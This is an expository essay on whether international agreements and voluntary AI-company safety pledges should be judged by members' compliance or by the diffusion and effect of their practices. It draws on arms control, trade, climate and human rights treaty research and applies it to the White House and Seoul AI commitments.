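# Judging treaties and voluntary commitments by compliance or by diffusion

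## What it means to judge an agreement by compliance or by diffusion

States sign treaties and companies sign pledges to change how somebody behaves. Observers commonly judge whether an agreement worked in one of two ways. They can measure compliance by checking whether members do what the agreement requires, or they can measure diffusion by checking whether the practice in the agreement has spread, including to states or companies that never joined. The two measures can give different results, since every member may comply with an agreement that changes nothing, and an agreement's central practice may become common among outsiders even if most members break it.

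Scholars of international law and environmental politics did much of the early work on this question in the 1990s, with treaties on whaling and pollution in mind. People now ask the same question about AI developers, many of which have signed safety pledges that carry no penalty for breaking them.

### Joining an agreement and keeping it

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A state is a party once it has accepted the treaty as binding and the treaty is in force for it. Many treaties require ratification, a formal act that follows signature, before a state can become a party. A state that has signed but not ratified only has to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, while parties must carry out the treaty in good faith. A state that is not a party,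 an outsider, has no obligations under the treaty unless it consents to them. As an exception, the convention recognizes that a rule in a treaty can come to bind outsiders as customary international law, so lawyers have long accepted that a treaty's rules may spread beyond its parties.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise, usually by a company, to follow some practice whether or not a law requires it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that such measures carry no penalties and often aren't monitored. A company can stay out, claim to take part but do nothing, do only some of what it promised, or act in ways that nobody can verify. As with treaties, a company that signs a pledge is a party to it, and one that doesn't is an outsider.

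Participation means joining an agreement, and compliance means conduct that matches what the agreement requires of those who joined. "Adherence" can mean either. Suppose forty companies could sign a pledge and someone reports that adherence is low. Perhaps only three signed and all three kept their word, or perhaps all forty signed and only three kept it. In the first case the sponsor needs to recruit more companies, while in the second it needs monitoring, penalties, or easier terms. Either way, three of the forty companies joined and complied, so a single figure for "adherence" cannot distinguish the two cases.

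Participation and compliance also depend on each other. The legal scholar Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, notes that governments write the rules they will later have to follow, and can ensure good compliance by setting a low standard. When the standard is high, states often delay joining until they can meet it. This is a form of screening, in which an agreement tends to attract those who already behave as it requires.

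### Conduct that matches and conduct that changes

*Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) uses the political scientist Oran Young's definition of compliance, which is that "actual behavior of a given subject conforms to prescribed behavior". This definition doesn't include the reasons for the behavior or implementation, meaning the laws and agencies that a government sets up to put an agreement into practice. A government can pass the laws and still fall short of what it promised, or do what it promised without passing any.

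For most of their history, Raustiala writes, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch. The quotas had almost no effect, yet compliance looked nearly perfect, though evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their economies had collapsed and pollution had fallen with output, not because of the treaties.

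The effect of an agreement is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Analysts can't observe the latter, so they have to estimate it. Sometimes a natural experiment helps, where one place changes a rule and otherwise similar places do not. Raustiala gives the example of speed limits. Most traffic exceeds the limit, so strict compliance is poor. But when Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5% in the opening months. The comparison is not clean, because many of the new speeders came from out of state, perhaps attracted by the absence of a limit. It still suggests that the limit had been slowing some drivers down, even though most broke it.

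Effectiveness is the extent to which an agreement's effects serve its purpose. Problems such as pollution and overfishing have many causes, and analysts can rarely isolate one treaty's contribution to solving them. Raustiala therefore looks only for observable change in behaviour in the desired direction. By that test, the whaling quotas failed despite their compliance record, because they had very little depth. An agreement's depth is how far it requires its parties to depart from what they would have done anyway.

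### Norms and diffusion

One way an agreement could matter to someone who never joined it is through norms. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as a civilised state or a responsible company. A shared sense of "ought" distinguishes norms from other rules. People disapprove when someone breaks a norm, and they approve when someone keeps it, unless they have absorbed it so fully that keeping it draws no comment.

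A norm is a shared judgement, so the evidence for it lies largely in what people feel they must justify. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the United States, which kept using land mines in South Korea and kept explaining why it had to. Without a norm against mines, they argue, American officials would have had nothing to explain. Because the United States kept using mines despite the norm, they treat the existence of a norm and a change in behaviour as separate facts. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) warns that policy discussions often apply the word "norm" to instruments that are not norms. A signed pledge is one such instrument. It may express an existing norm, help to create one, or do neither.

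Diffusion is the process by which one organisation's adoption of a practice makes others more likely to adopt it. The definition comes from work on governments. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2004) write that a policy choice in one country changes the probability of policy choices in others. *Transnational diffusion*, a review of that literature, extends the idea beyond national governments and beyond policies, so it can also cover companies and their safety practices.

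A practice can become common without diffusion. If ten companies start testing their products in the same month because a new law requires it, the practice has spread, but no company has influenced another. When companies do copy one another, an agreement deserves credit only if they would have copied less without it. An agreement's effect on outsiders is called spillover, and it can be harmful. For example, if signatories hold a product back, a less careful outsider may rush to take their customers.

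### Ten developers and one pledge

Suppose that ten companies develop advanced AI, and four of them sign a pledge to have outside experts test every new model before release. Two of the four keep the pledge, but they were already testing and would have continued without it. The other two do not test. Of the six companies that did not sign, three do nothing and three begin testing. Those three would not have started without the pledge, which turned a little-known practice of two companies into a visible sign of a serious developer.

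| Group | Companies | Test, with the pledge | Would test without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories that keep it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Signatories that break it | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outsiders that copy it | 3 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Outsiders that ignore it | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 10 | 5 | 2 | +3 |

Four of the ten companies signed the pledge, so participation is 40%. Two of the four kept it, so compliance is 50%, but those two would have tested anyway. The pledge's whole effect came through diffusion to three companies that did not sign it but now test because of it. A critic who audits only the signatories will miss this effect and probably dismiss the pledge. An enthusiast who credits the pledge with all five companies that test overstates its effect by two companies.

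The gap between the measures shows up in the arithmetic. Let *y* be 1 for a company that tests with the pledge in place and 0 for one that does not, and let *y₀* be the same thing for a world without the pledge. Then:

- compliance rate = (sum of *y* over signatories) ÷ (number of signatories)
- effect = sum of (*y* − *y₀*) over all companies

The compliance rate leaves out both *y₀* and the outsiders, so the same rate is consistent with very different effects. If the two companies that kept the pledge had started testing because of it, compliance would still be 50%, but the effect would rise from three companies to five. In the original case, those two would have tested anyway. If the three outsiders would also have copied them without the pledge, then the pledge has no effect, even though compliance is still 50% and testing spreads just as far.

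The example simplifies reality in three ways. It treats testing as something a company either does or does not do. It gives every company equal weight, although testing matters more at a company whose models are more dangerous. Most importantly, it supplies the column headed "Would test without it", which real observers have to estimate and disagree about.

### Three questions that get run together

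People arguing over such agreements tend to mix up three questions: whether the signatories kept their word, whether the agreement changed anything, and whether it was worth making. Half of the ten developers kept their word, and the agreement changed something at three companies. Whether it was worth making can't be determined from the table.

Whether signatories kept their word matters in its own right. A customer who bought a product because of a company's promise, or a legislator who held back a bill because of one, has a fair complaint if the company broke it, whatever good the promise did elsewhere. To judge compliance, an observer needs the text of the agreement and a record of what the signatories did. Similarly, a traffic court compares a driver's speed with the limit and doesn't need to ask whether limits make roads safer. Someone deciding whether to keep the limit does need to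 ask that, and has to compare the road's safety with what it would be without the limit.

Judging whether an agreement was worth making takes still more information. One has to know whether the practice does any good, since companies can change their behaviour by adopting a useless test. One also has to count the agreement's harms, among which Wang and colleagues would include the risk that a public commitment gives an illusion of action while the company changes nothing. Finally, one has to compare the agreement with the best thing its sponsors could have obtained instead, whereas measuring its effect only requires comparing it with no agreement. A pledge that changed the behaviour of three developers was not worth making if it delayed a law that would have changed the behaviour of eight, but it was worth making if no law was on offer and the pledge took only an afternoon.

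It doesn't follow that an agreement was pointless if half its signatories broke it, or that a pledge succeeded if everyone now does what it called for.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

Two pledges by AI companies recur in this debate. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted in July 2023. The companies agreed to red-team their models (attack them deliberately to find faults) with internal and external testers; work toward sharing information about risks with one another and governments; protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; reward people who report vulnerabilities; develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated sound and images; publish reports on what their models can and cannot do; prioritize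 research on societal risks such as bias; and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the text. Each company was to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on severe risks from its most capable models, before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could reduce its risks enough. The Seoul text also calls for internal accountability and for public transparency about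 how companies carry out the commitments.

Both pledges gained members. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight companies that joined its pledge in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that studies the safety of frontier models.

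Whether a signatory has broken a commitment depends on how the commitment is worded. Where the July 2023 text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. A signatory that released a weaker model had nothing to comply with on those points. Wang and colleagues report that for the September signatories, the benchmark became the company's own most advanced model. For several commitments, such as giving priority to a field of research, it is not obvious when a company has done enough. The Seoul pledge is easier to check in one respect, because anyone can see whether a company published its framework by the deadline. Its most demanding promise is much harder to check, because it applies only when a company concludes that its model has passed a threshold the company set itself.

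METR notes that AI companies began publishing policies of the Seoul type in September 2023, eight months before the summit. Signatories that already had one could meet the publication requirement without doing anything new, like the two developers in the example that were testing before they signed.

The sponsors hoped for more than compliance. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government's press release announcing the Seoul pledge, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called the pledge a precedent for global standards, and South Korea's minister predicted that it would become a best practice across the industry. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected it to speed up shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The White House instead presented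 its own pledge as a first step toward binding law.

The White House commitments spread to some extent through the Seoul commitments, which repeat all eight items, in condensed form, as current best practice. Seven of the sixteen original Seoul signatories (G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu) had never signed the White House version. They took on its items by signing the Seoul commitments, but signing does not show that they follow those items.

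## What a compliance rate measures

In the 1990s, American lawyers and political scientists disagreed sharply over whether a high compliance rate is evidence that an agreement works.

### The case for expecting compliance

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that states generally tend to keep their treaties. They were answering the realists, who explain state behavior by power and self-interest and expect states to break treaties whenever they would gain from it.

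Neither side had a reliable compliance rate. The legal scholar Louis Henkin had written that nearly all nations keep nearly all of their obligations nearly all of the time. Chayes and Chayes complain that people kept repeating this without evidence, and they doubt that anyone could supply it. It is unclear, for example, how a statistician should weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its respect for its borders with Turkey and Jordan. When a rule tells states to refrain from something, there is no natural count of the occasions on which they could have broken it, so a compliance rate has no obvious denominator.

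They therefore adopt the working assumption that states tend to comply, and defend it as plausible and useful. Officials have little time, so they follow an existing rule instead of weighing its advantages and disadvantages again every week. States don't have to join treaties they dislike, and years of negotiation fit the text to their interests and sometimes change how they see those interests. Officials also feel bound by law. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence with no treaty against it, the United States would have made some limited military or political response. Building the same system in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would have put the whole relationship at risk.

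Chayes and Chayes think that deliberate cheating is rare, and that states more often fall short for three other reasons. One is ambiguity. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbade import quotas, so lawyers in the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese steel producers to limit their American sales "voluntarily". Because the United States had imposed no official quota, lawyers could argue either way about whether it had broken the rule.

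Another cause of non-compliance is lack of capacity. Any government can obey a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere by not conducting them. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% has to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers, which takes laws, inspectors and money. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries, most of which could not do so without technical help.

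The third cause is the time it takes to carry out a treaty. The START treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union seven years to cut their nuclear arsenals, so an observer who checks such a treaty in its second year will find much of the work unfinished.

Chayes and Chayes, as lawyers, think of these causes as defences. If the other parties accept a defence, there was strictly speaking no violation, so the number of violations depends partly on which defences they accept.

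### An acceptable level

Chayes and Chayes argue that a treaty needs only a level of compliance that is acceptable given the interests it protects, rather than strict compliance. They compare this to speeding. American police tolerate traffic that runs perhaps ten miles per hour above the limit, and the authorities try to contain speeding because they could never abolish it. The acceptable level of compliance varies with the treaty, and should be higher where each party has more at stake in the others' performance.

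Their best example comes from arms control, where one would expect the least tolerance for violations. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, pointing across Siberia. It denied the breach for years before admitting it and agreeing to eliminate the radar. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty, because the basic bargain that neither side would deploy a missile defence still held.

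Whether the parties accept an agreement is a sensible test of whether it will survive, but an agreement they accept may do little good. The whaling states, for example, found the whaling quotas perfectly acceptable. Chayes and Chayes mention this case in a footnote, where they say compliance may still be a "fair first approximation" for effectiveness, as long as one keeps exceptions like whaling in mind. Their critics thought it was a poor approximation and had a theory to explain why.

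### The orchestra that plays easy pieces

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call Chayes and Chayes and their allies the managerial school because they treat breaches as problems to manage through consultation, technical help and transparency. Downs and his co-authors accept the school's findings that states generally comply and seldom punish one another for breaches, but reject its conclusion that punishment matters little.

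They compare the managerialists to a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music, and she can learn very little from counting mistakes until she accounts for the difficulty of the pieces.

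States choose which treaties to sign, and some treaties demand more of them than others. Downs and colleagues call this depth, and propose to estimate it by comparing what a treaty requires with the situation when states signed it, or with the trend before that. They admit that both estimates are crude.

Their argument about depth starts from a model of two trading states. Each is better off if both cut tariffs than if neither does. But each government does best when its partner cuts tariffs while it keeps protecting its own industries, whose support it wants. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

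Suppose that a state which cheats will face high tariffs for some number of periods, *T*, before cooperation resumes. Let *C* be what a state gets in each period when both keep the treaty, *D* what it gets in the period when it cheats, and *N* what it gets in each period of punishment. Let *δ* be the weight that it gives to the next period compared with the present one. In symbols, cheating does not pay as long as

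*D* − *C* ≤ (*C* − *N*) × (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ)

The left side is the temptation to cheat, and the right side is what the cheater loses through punishment. A deeper treaty raises the benefit of cooperation, *C* − *N*, but in this model it raises the temptation faster, so the punishment has to last longer for the inequality to hold.

Downs and colleagues consider a case where both states would charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty and *δ* is 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5%. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5%, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain it. No threat, not even ending cooperation forever, can sustain a cut of more than about 37%. To deter cheating, the punishment must make the cheat lose at least as much as it gained, so a punishment that only matches the harm to the victim may be too weak, even if it looks fair.

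Governments that can't or won't punish one another will therefore sign something closer to the 5% treaty. They will keep it, and nobody will need to punish anyone. Because they made only promises they could keep without enforcement, an observer may wrongly infer from this record that states don't need enforcement to keep their promises.

The argument depends on treaties resembling prisoner's dilemmas. Many agreements are more like choosing which side of the road to drive on, where nobody gains by breaking the rule once others follow it. Downs and colleagues concede that if most important treaties are like this, their argument "fizzles". Since nobody can directly observe what governments stand to gain, they look instead at whether deep treaties without enforcement are rare, and at why states have broken treaties.

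### Evidence on depth and enforcement

The major arms control treaties of the cold war were mostly shallow. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze launchers for intercontinental missiles at the number each side already had or was building. The next agreement, SALT II, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%, close to what both sides were already planning. In trade, by contrast, enforcement grew stronger as commitments grew deeper. Under GATT, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When states agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling stands unless every member votes to reject it.

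Downs and colleagues consider the Montreal Protocol relatively shallow, since most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. That timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because countries and companies might have cut early in anticipation of the treaty, which would make those cuts part of its effect. The parties also strengthened the protocol. In 1987 they agreed to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons by 2000, and by 1990 they had agreed to end it by that date. Chayes and Chayes use this history to argue that a modest treaty can be a good way to begin.

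Some deep agreements do lack enforcement provisions. The START treaty, for example, cut nuclear delivery vehicles by about 30% and warheads by 40%. Downs and colleagues reply that it may be shallower than it appears, because the cuts are large compared with the plans of a Soviet Union that no longer existed. The reply is reasonable, but it makes their case depend heavily on the choice of baseline, and a critic with enough freedom to choose the baseline could make almost any deep treaty look shallow.

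Breaches are more informative, because governments can choose which treaties to sign more carefully than they can choose which will later fail. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was among the most ambitious arms control agreements ever made, and its parties broke it repeatedly. It let them convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. Some of the treaty's terms were vague, but the tonnage limit was specific, and exceeding it doesn't indicate a lack of capacity.

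Until 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, and tankers discharged between three and thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and almost every owner complied even though the tanks were expensive. Managerialists credit transparency, since an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues credit the power of ports to detain ships that lacked the right certificate, which cost the owner some $20,000 a day. Both changes came at the same time, so it is unclear from this case which one led owners to comply.

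Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, changing prices and the spread of ideas have done more for compliance than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They add that policymakers know much less about using those forces than about using penalties. Their evidence shows that a good record on shallow agreements cannot be used to predict how states would behave under deep ones, but it does not show that every deep agreement needs penalties.

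### Russia and the 1990 baseline

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. For most countries, the limit was a percentage of their 1990 emissions. Russia's was 100%, so it only had to emit no more than it had in 1990.

The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991, and Russian industry collapsed. By the time negotiators met in Kyoto, Russia's emissions were already far below the limit it would agree to there. They stayed below it through 2012, so Russia met its target without having to change anything for the climate.

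Russia's target under the Kyoto Protocol was above its 1997 emissions, so it could have emitted much more than it did and still complied. The protocol also allowed countries to sell allowances they didn't need. A buyer could use Russia's surplus, which critics called "hot air", to meet its own target, and both countries would then have complied without either cutting emissions because of the protocol.

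Raustiala warns against judging such coincidental compliance from a snapshot. Writing in 2000, he expected former Soviet states to fall out of compliance with many environmental treaties as their economies recovered, unless they also changed how they produced things. Russia, however, stayed in compliance with Kyoto. Its economy grew strongly in the 2000s, but its emissions remained well below the 1990 level. Even a compliance record that lasts for years can be a coincidence if the baseline is generous enough.

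### Who signs Article VIII

A compliance rate can mislead because of an agreement's depth, meaning what it requires, and also because of who joins. The best-known dispute about this second effect, called screening, concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement forbids members to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as buying imports, without the fund's approval. Governments could join without accepting that obligation, because transitional rules let them keep existing restrictions until they chose to accept Article VIII. Researchers can therefore compare members that have accepted the obligation with members that have not.

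In a 2000 article in the *American Political Science Review*, Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted the IMF's Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments than those that had not, even after she allowed for differences in their economic circumstances. She concluded that the legal commitment itself constrained them.

Her critic, Von Stein (2005), asked why those governments had signed, and argued in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that researchers have to account for every reason a state joins, including reasons they cannot observe directly.

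Suppose ten of twenty finance ministers are determined to keep payments open. All ten sign a treaty requiring this, and nine of them keep payments open. The other ten ministers don't sign, and four of them keep payments open anyway. The signatories' record is 90%, against 40% for the rest, but the treaty may have had no effect. A researcher can compare countries with similar growth and trade, but that won't remove the problem if the data don't measure determination.

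Von Stein reanalyzed Article VIII with a statistical model that allows unobserved reasons for signing to affect later conduct as well. She found that those reasons mattered a great deal and that, after accounting for them, the commitment itself did little to constrain signatories.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection is a problem but disputed her answer. They point out that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence that it screens does not show that it fails to constrain. A government might sign because it already favours open payments, and then keep them open in a crisis because it signed. They also criticised her estimator. It relies on strong assumptions about how the unobserved factors are distributed, and it is statistically inconsistent, meaning that more data would not necessarily bring the estimate closer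 to the truth. By their account, selection bias explains little of the difference between the two sets of results.

The exchange did not settle how large the effect of Article VIII is. Both sides agree that the difference between the signatories' record and the outsiders' does not by itself measure the treaty's effect. Raustiala describes Article VIII as a goal that governments work toward, for instance to reassure investors, and this complicates the estimate further. If a government removes its restrictions to qualify, the treaty has changed its behaviour before it signs. A model that treats the government's readiness to comply as mere selection will then underestimate the treaty's effect.

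### Against compliance, and for it

Raustiala distinguishes compliance from effectiveness. He argues that if nearly all nations keep nearly all of their obligations, as Henkin optimistically remarked, international law may be very powerful, or it may merely describe what nations do anyway. For example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars many states from developing nuclear weapons when they have no intention of developing any.

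According to a reply on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Lisa Martin's essay *Against Compliance* argues that compliance is the wrong outcome for studying the effects of international law, and that scholars should measure governments' policies directly and compare them with what would have happened without the law. The blogger accepts much of this argument. For example, a professor who promises each year not to embezzle money will keep the promise, but would not have embezzled without it.

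The blogger still wants to keep compliance as a variable because researchers can study cases where complying is inconvenient. For example, an election may bring in a party with different preferences, and the new government inherits commitments it might never have made. If it keeps them anyway, screening is a less likely explanation. Other researchers run experiments that vary how burdensome compliance would be and ask politicians whether they would support it. These methods answer part of Martin's objection by adding a comparison that a compliance rate alone lacks.

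Putnam (2020) makes a different case in a draft chapter, *Resurrecting Compliance in Assessing Law's Impact on Behavior*. She agrees that a state can comply without changing, improve greatly and still fall short, or get worse without breaking the rule. But a law draws a line between what it permits and what it prohibits, and she thinks that studying its influence without the idea of compliance is like describing a rainstorm without the words "wet" and "dry". She would have researchers record which side of the line a state is on, how far it is from the line, and in which direction it is moving, all of which require some view of where the line is.

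The line between compliance and violation can be hard to find. Howse and Teitel (2010), in *Beyond Compliance*, object that compliance studies assume a rule has a stable, agreed meaning and then check whether states obey it, although much of what happens to a rule in practice is interpretation. In the 1980s, for instance, the Pentagon set up a legal unit to keep tests of space-based missile defences within the ABM Treaty. The unit applied its internal rules conscientiously and found that the tests complied. But the rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted the same reasoning from Moscow, so one could also score the tests as not complying at all.

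Putnam largely shares this view of interpretation. She argues that the line between legal and illegal conduct depends partly on how people have used the rule before, and that it can differ between places and shift over time. She sees this as a reason to study how states, courts and lawyers come to accept a certain line, and who benefits from it. Howse and Teitel conclude instead that scholars should look past compliance to the other effects of law. Companies may use an international rule as a benchmark when choosing suppliers or designing ships, whether or not their governments have put it into practice. A rule may also shape the terms of a negotiated bargain that departs from it. Counting which states obeyed would miss both effects.

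The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. A compliance rate is easy to produce for a rule such as "publish a report by 1 March", where interpretation matters little. But the accuracy of a rate for a rule such as "do not test components of a missile defence" depends on how the rule is interpreted, so whoever publishes the rate should state the interpretation they used.

### Uses of a compliance rate

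The compliance rate matters most where each party acts in reliance on the others' promises. Howse and Teitel, despite their doubts, accept that peace, disarmament and trade treaties often rest on reciprocity. A state that gives up its weapons while its rival secretly builds more is in danger, even if the treaty has reduced the average size of arsenals. Knowing whether its rival is complying matters more to that state than knowing why.

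Murphy (2014), in *Varieties of Effectiveness*, gives a practical reason to study compliance. International law would have little point if nobody followed it and nothing could change that, while if everyone followed it, the urgent question would be whether it made any difference. Compliance is actually high but imperfect, so where more of it would do good, people can try to raise it before settling how much of the present level the law has caused. Murphy also notes that there are few states compared with the number of people under a domestic legal system. A breach by one powerful state can encourage others and lead to a wider decline in compliance, so a falling rate is worth watching even when its level is hard to interpret.

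A list of breaches is often more useful than a compliance rate because it lets an observer ask what caused each breach. The rate counts all non-compliant parties alike, even when they need different remedies. A government that missed its reports under the Montreal Protocol because it lacked trained staff needed technical help, while a navy that built its carriers almost 3,000 tons over the limit needed a reason to fear the consequences.

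## Whether low compliance shows that an agreement failed

People often treat a poor compliance record as proof that an agreement failed. Spelled out, their argument has three premises:

1. Most parties break the agreement's rule.
2. A rule that most parties break does not affect their conduct.
3. A rule that does not affect its parties' conduct has no effect.

If all three premises are true, the agreement had no effect, and so it failed. The argument is valid, but people who use it usually offer evidence only that most parties break the rule, and assume the other two premises.

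Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, criticizes a double standard. Scholars have learned not to conclude that an international law works just because states comply with it, since those states may have promised only what they were going to do anyway. Yet some commentators still conclude that a law doesn't work because states break it. Some even take a single breach as proof that international law in general is useless. The legal scholar Peter Spiro called this the "Perfect Compliance Fallacy" in a blog post about Ukraine in March 2014, just after Russian troops moved into Crimea. Few people reason this way about domestic law, for example by concluding from a burglary that the law against burglary has no effect.

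Meyer calls a law effective if a state would have behaved differently without it, whether or not the difference serves the law's purpose. He points out that an observer can therefore measure effectiveness without settling exactly what the law requires, but needs to settle that to measure compliance.

### Deciding who broke the rule

Showing that most parties break a rule requires deciding what the rule means, which was difficult for the ABM Treaty, and how far a party may fall short before it counts as breaking the rule. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) treats compliance as a matter of degree, because rampant corruption in a country's courts differs in kind from an occasional delay in bringing someone to trial.

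Meyer adds that states often break a rule, or accuse others of breaking it, to argue about what it should mean. He cites the legal scholar Monica Hakimi, who studied the measures some states took against Iran over possible violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Critics sometimes saw the measures themselves as breaches of international law. Hakimi interprets them as part of an attempt to make new law.

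Meyer thinks the usual picture of compliance comes from courts, where a judge looks back at what a state did and rules it legal or illegal. Under many treaties, no court has the last word, and the parties negotiate over breaches among themselves. When a party to the Montreal Protocol falls short, for example, a committee considers the case and makes recommendations, and then a meeting of all the parties decides what to do. In deciding, the parties also make the obligation more precise for the future. A state that argues its case in such a meeting is still taking part in the agreement, even if it loses.

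This argument can excuse too much, since any violator can claim to be proposing a new interpretation. It is most convincing when a state gives its reasons publicly and answers objections. It is weak when the commitment is a plain numerical target, such as a 40% cut in emissions.

### Falling short of a large promise

Even when most parties clearly break a rule, they may behave better than they would have without it. Imagine two agreements to reduce emissions, each among countries of equal size that would have cut their emissions by 4% anyway. Agreement A requires a cut of 5%, and every party complies. Agreement B requires a cut of 40%. A quarter of its parties comply, while the rest cut by 10%.

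| | Agreement A | Agreement B |
|---|---|---|
| Required cut | 5% | 40% |
| Compliance rate | 100% | 25% |
| Average cut | 5% | 17.5% |
| Cut without the agreement | 4% | 4% |
| Effect | 1 point | 13.5 points |

The average cut under B is (¼ × 40%) + (¾ × 10%) = 17.5%. Three-quarters of B's parties broke their promise, but B reduced emissions 13.5 times as much as A did.

B also has the larger effect under much worse assumptions. If the countries that broke B had ignored it completely and cut only the 4% they were going to cut anyway, its effect would still be 9 points. If no country had complied but all of them had cut by 10%, its effect would be 6 points. Screening would reduce the effect more. If the compliant quarter had already planned to cut by 40%, B would have affected only the countries that broke it, by 6 points each, or an average of 4.5 points across all the parties.

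The example shows that low compliance and a large effect can go together, but not that they often do. A skeptic may ask why a country that plans to break its promise would make even a partial effort. Meyer offers several reasons. Many environmental treaties penalize deliberate or egregious breaches but help governments that try and fall short, so a government can reduce its penalty by trying. Meyer also draws on work by Andrew Moravcsik and Tom Ginsburg, who argue that governments, often in new democracies, join agreements to constrain their successors. A government that supports independent courts might sign a human rights treaty because it expects to lose the next election to a party that doesn't. The new government may then break the treaty but still treat people better than it would have without it. Groups within a country may also push their government to join a treaty they expect it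 to break, because they can use the breach to demand change.

These are reasons to expect partial effort, but Meyer does not measure how common it is. Researchers have tried to measure it most persistently for human rights treaties.

### What happened after governments ratified

Human rights treaties are a hard test of the idea that widely broken rules still affect conduct. When a government breaks a trade agreement, others can respond by raising their own tariffs. But as Hathaway notes, a government that abuses its own citizens does not directly harm other states, so they have little incentive to police it.

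Hathaway collected data on 166 countries from 1960 to 1999, with 6,474 observations, each covering one country in one year. She studied genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's share of seats in parliament. To measure torture, she read the US State Department's annual human rights reports and gave each country a score from 1, for little or no torture, to 5, for rampant torture.

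She first checked whether countries kept the treaties they had ratified. Countries that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture had an average torture score of 2.70, barely better than the 2.76 for those that had not. The record on genocide was starker. About half the countries with no recorded genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention, but so had 47% of those where such killings took 64,000 to 128,000 lives in a year. (Her source also counted mass killings of political opponents, which the convention does not cover.)

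Hathaway used a separate test to judge whether the treaties had any effect, rather than inferring it from this record. She estimated how each country would be expected to behave given its wars, population, wealth, level of democracy and previous year's score, then checked whether countries that had ratified did better. She found that ratification was not reliably associated with better practices for any treaty, and that for several it seemed to be associated with worse ones.

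Some of the bad results depend on whether Hathaway allowed for lasting differences between countries. Countries that had ratified the Genocide Convention did worse than expected only when she allowed for them, while the bad result for the Convention against Torture was statistically significant only when she did not. The result for the Americas' regional torture convention was bad either way. Contrary to the general pattern, Hathaway found some evidence that full democracies had better practices when they had ratified.

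Hathaway's tentative explanation is that ratifying a treaty lets a government declare a position, which other governments reward. If nobody checks what the government does next, it can ratify without giving up much and face less pressure to change, so its practices may improve less than they would have without the treaty. She acknowledges that abusive governments may have been more inclined to ratify, and that outsiders may know more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

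Her study is the best support so far for the claim that widely broken rules don't improve conduct, but that support comes from these estimates, not from the compliance record.

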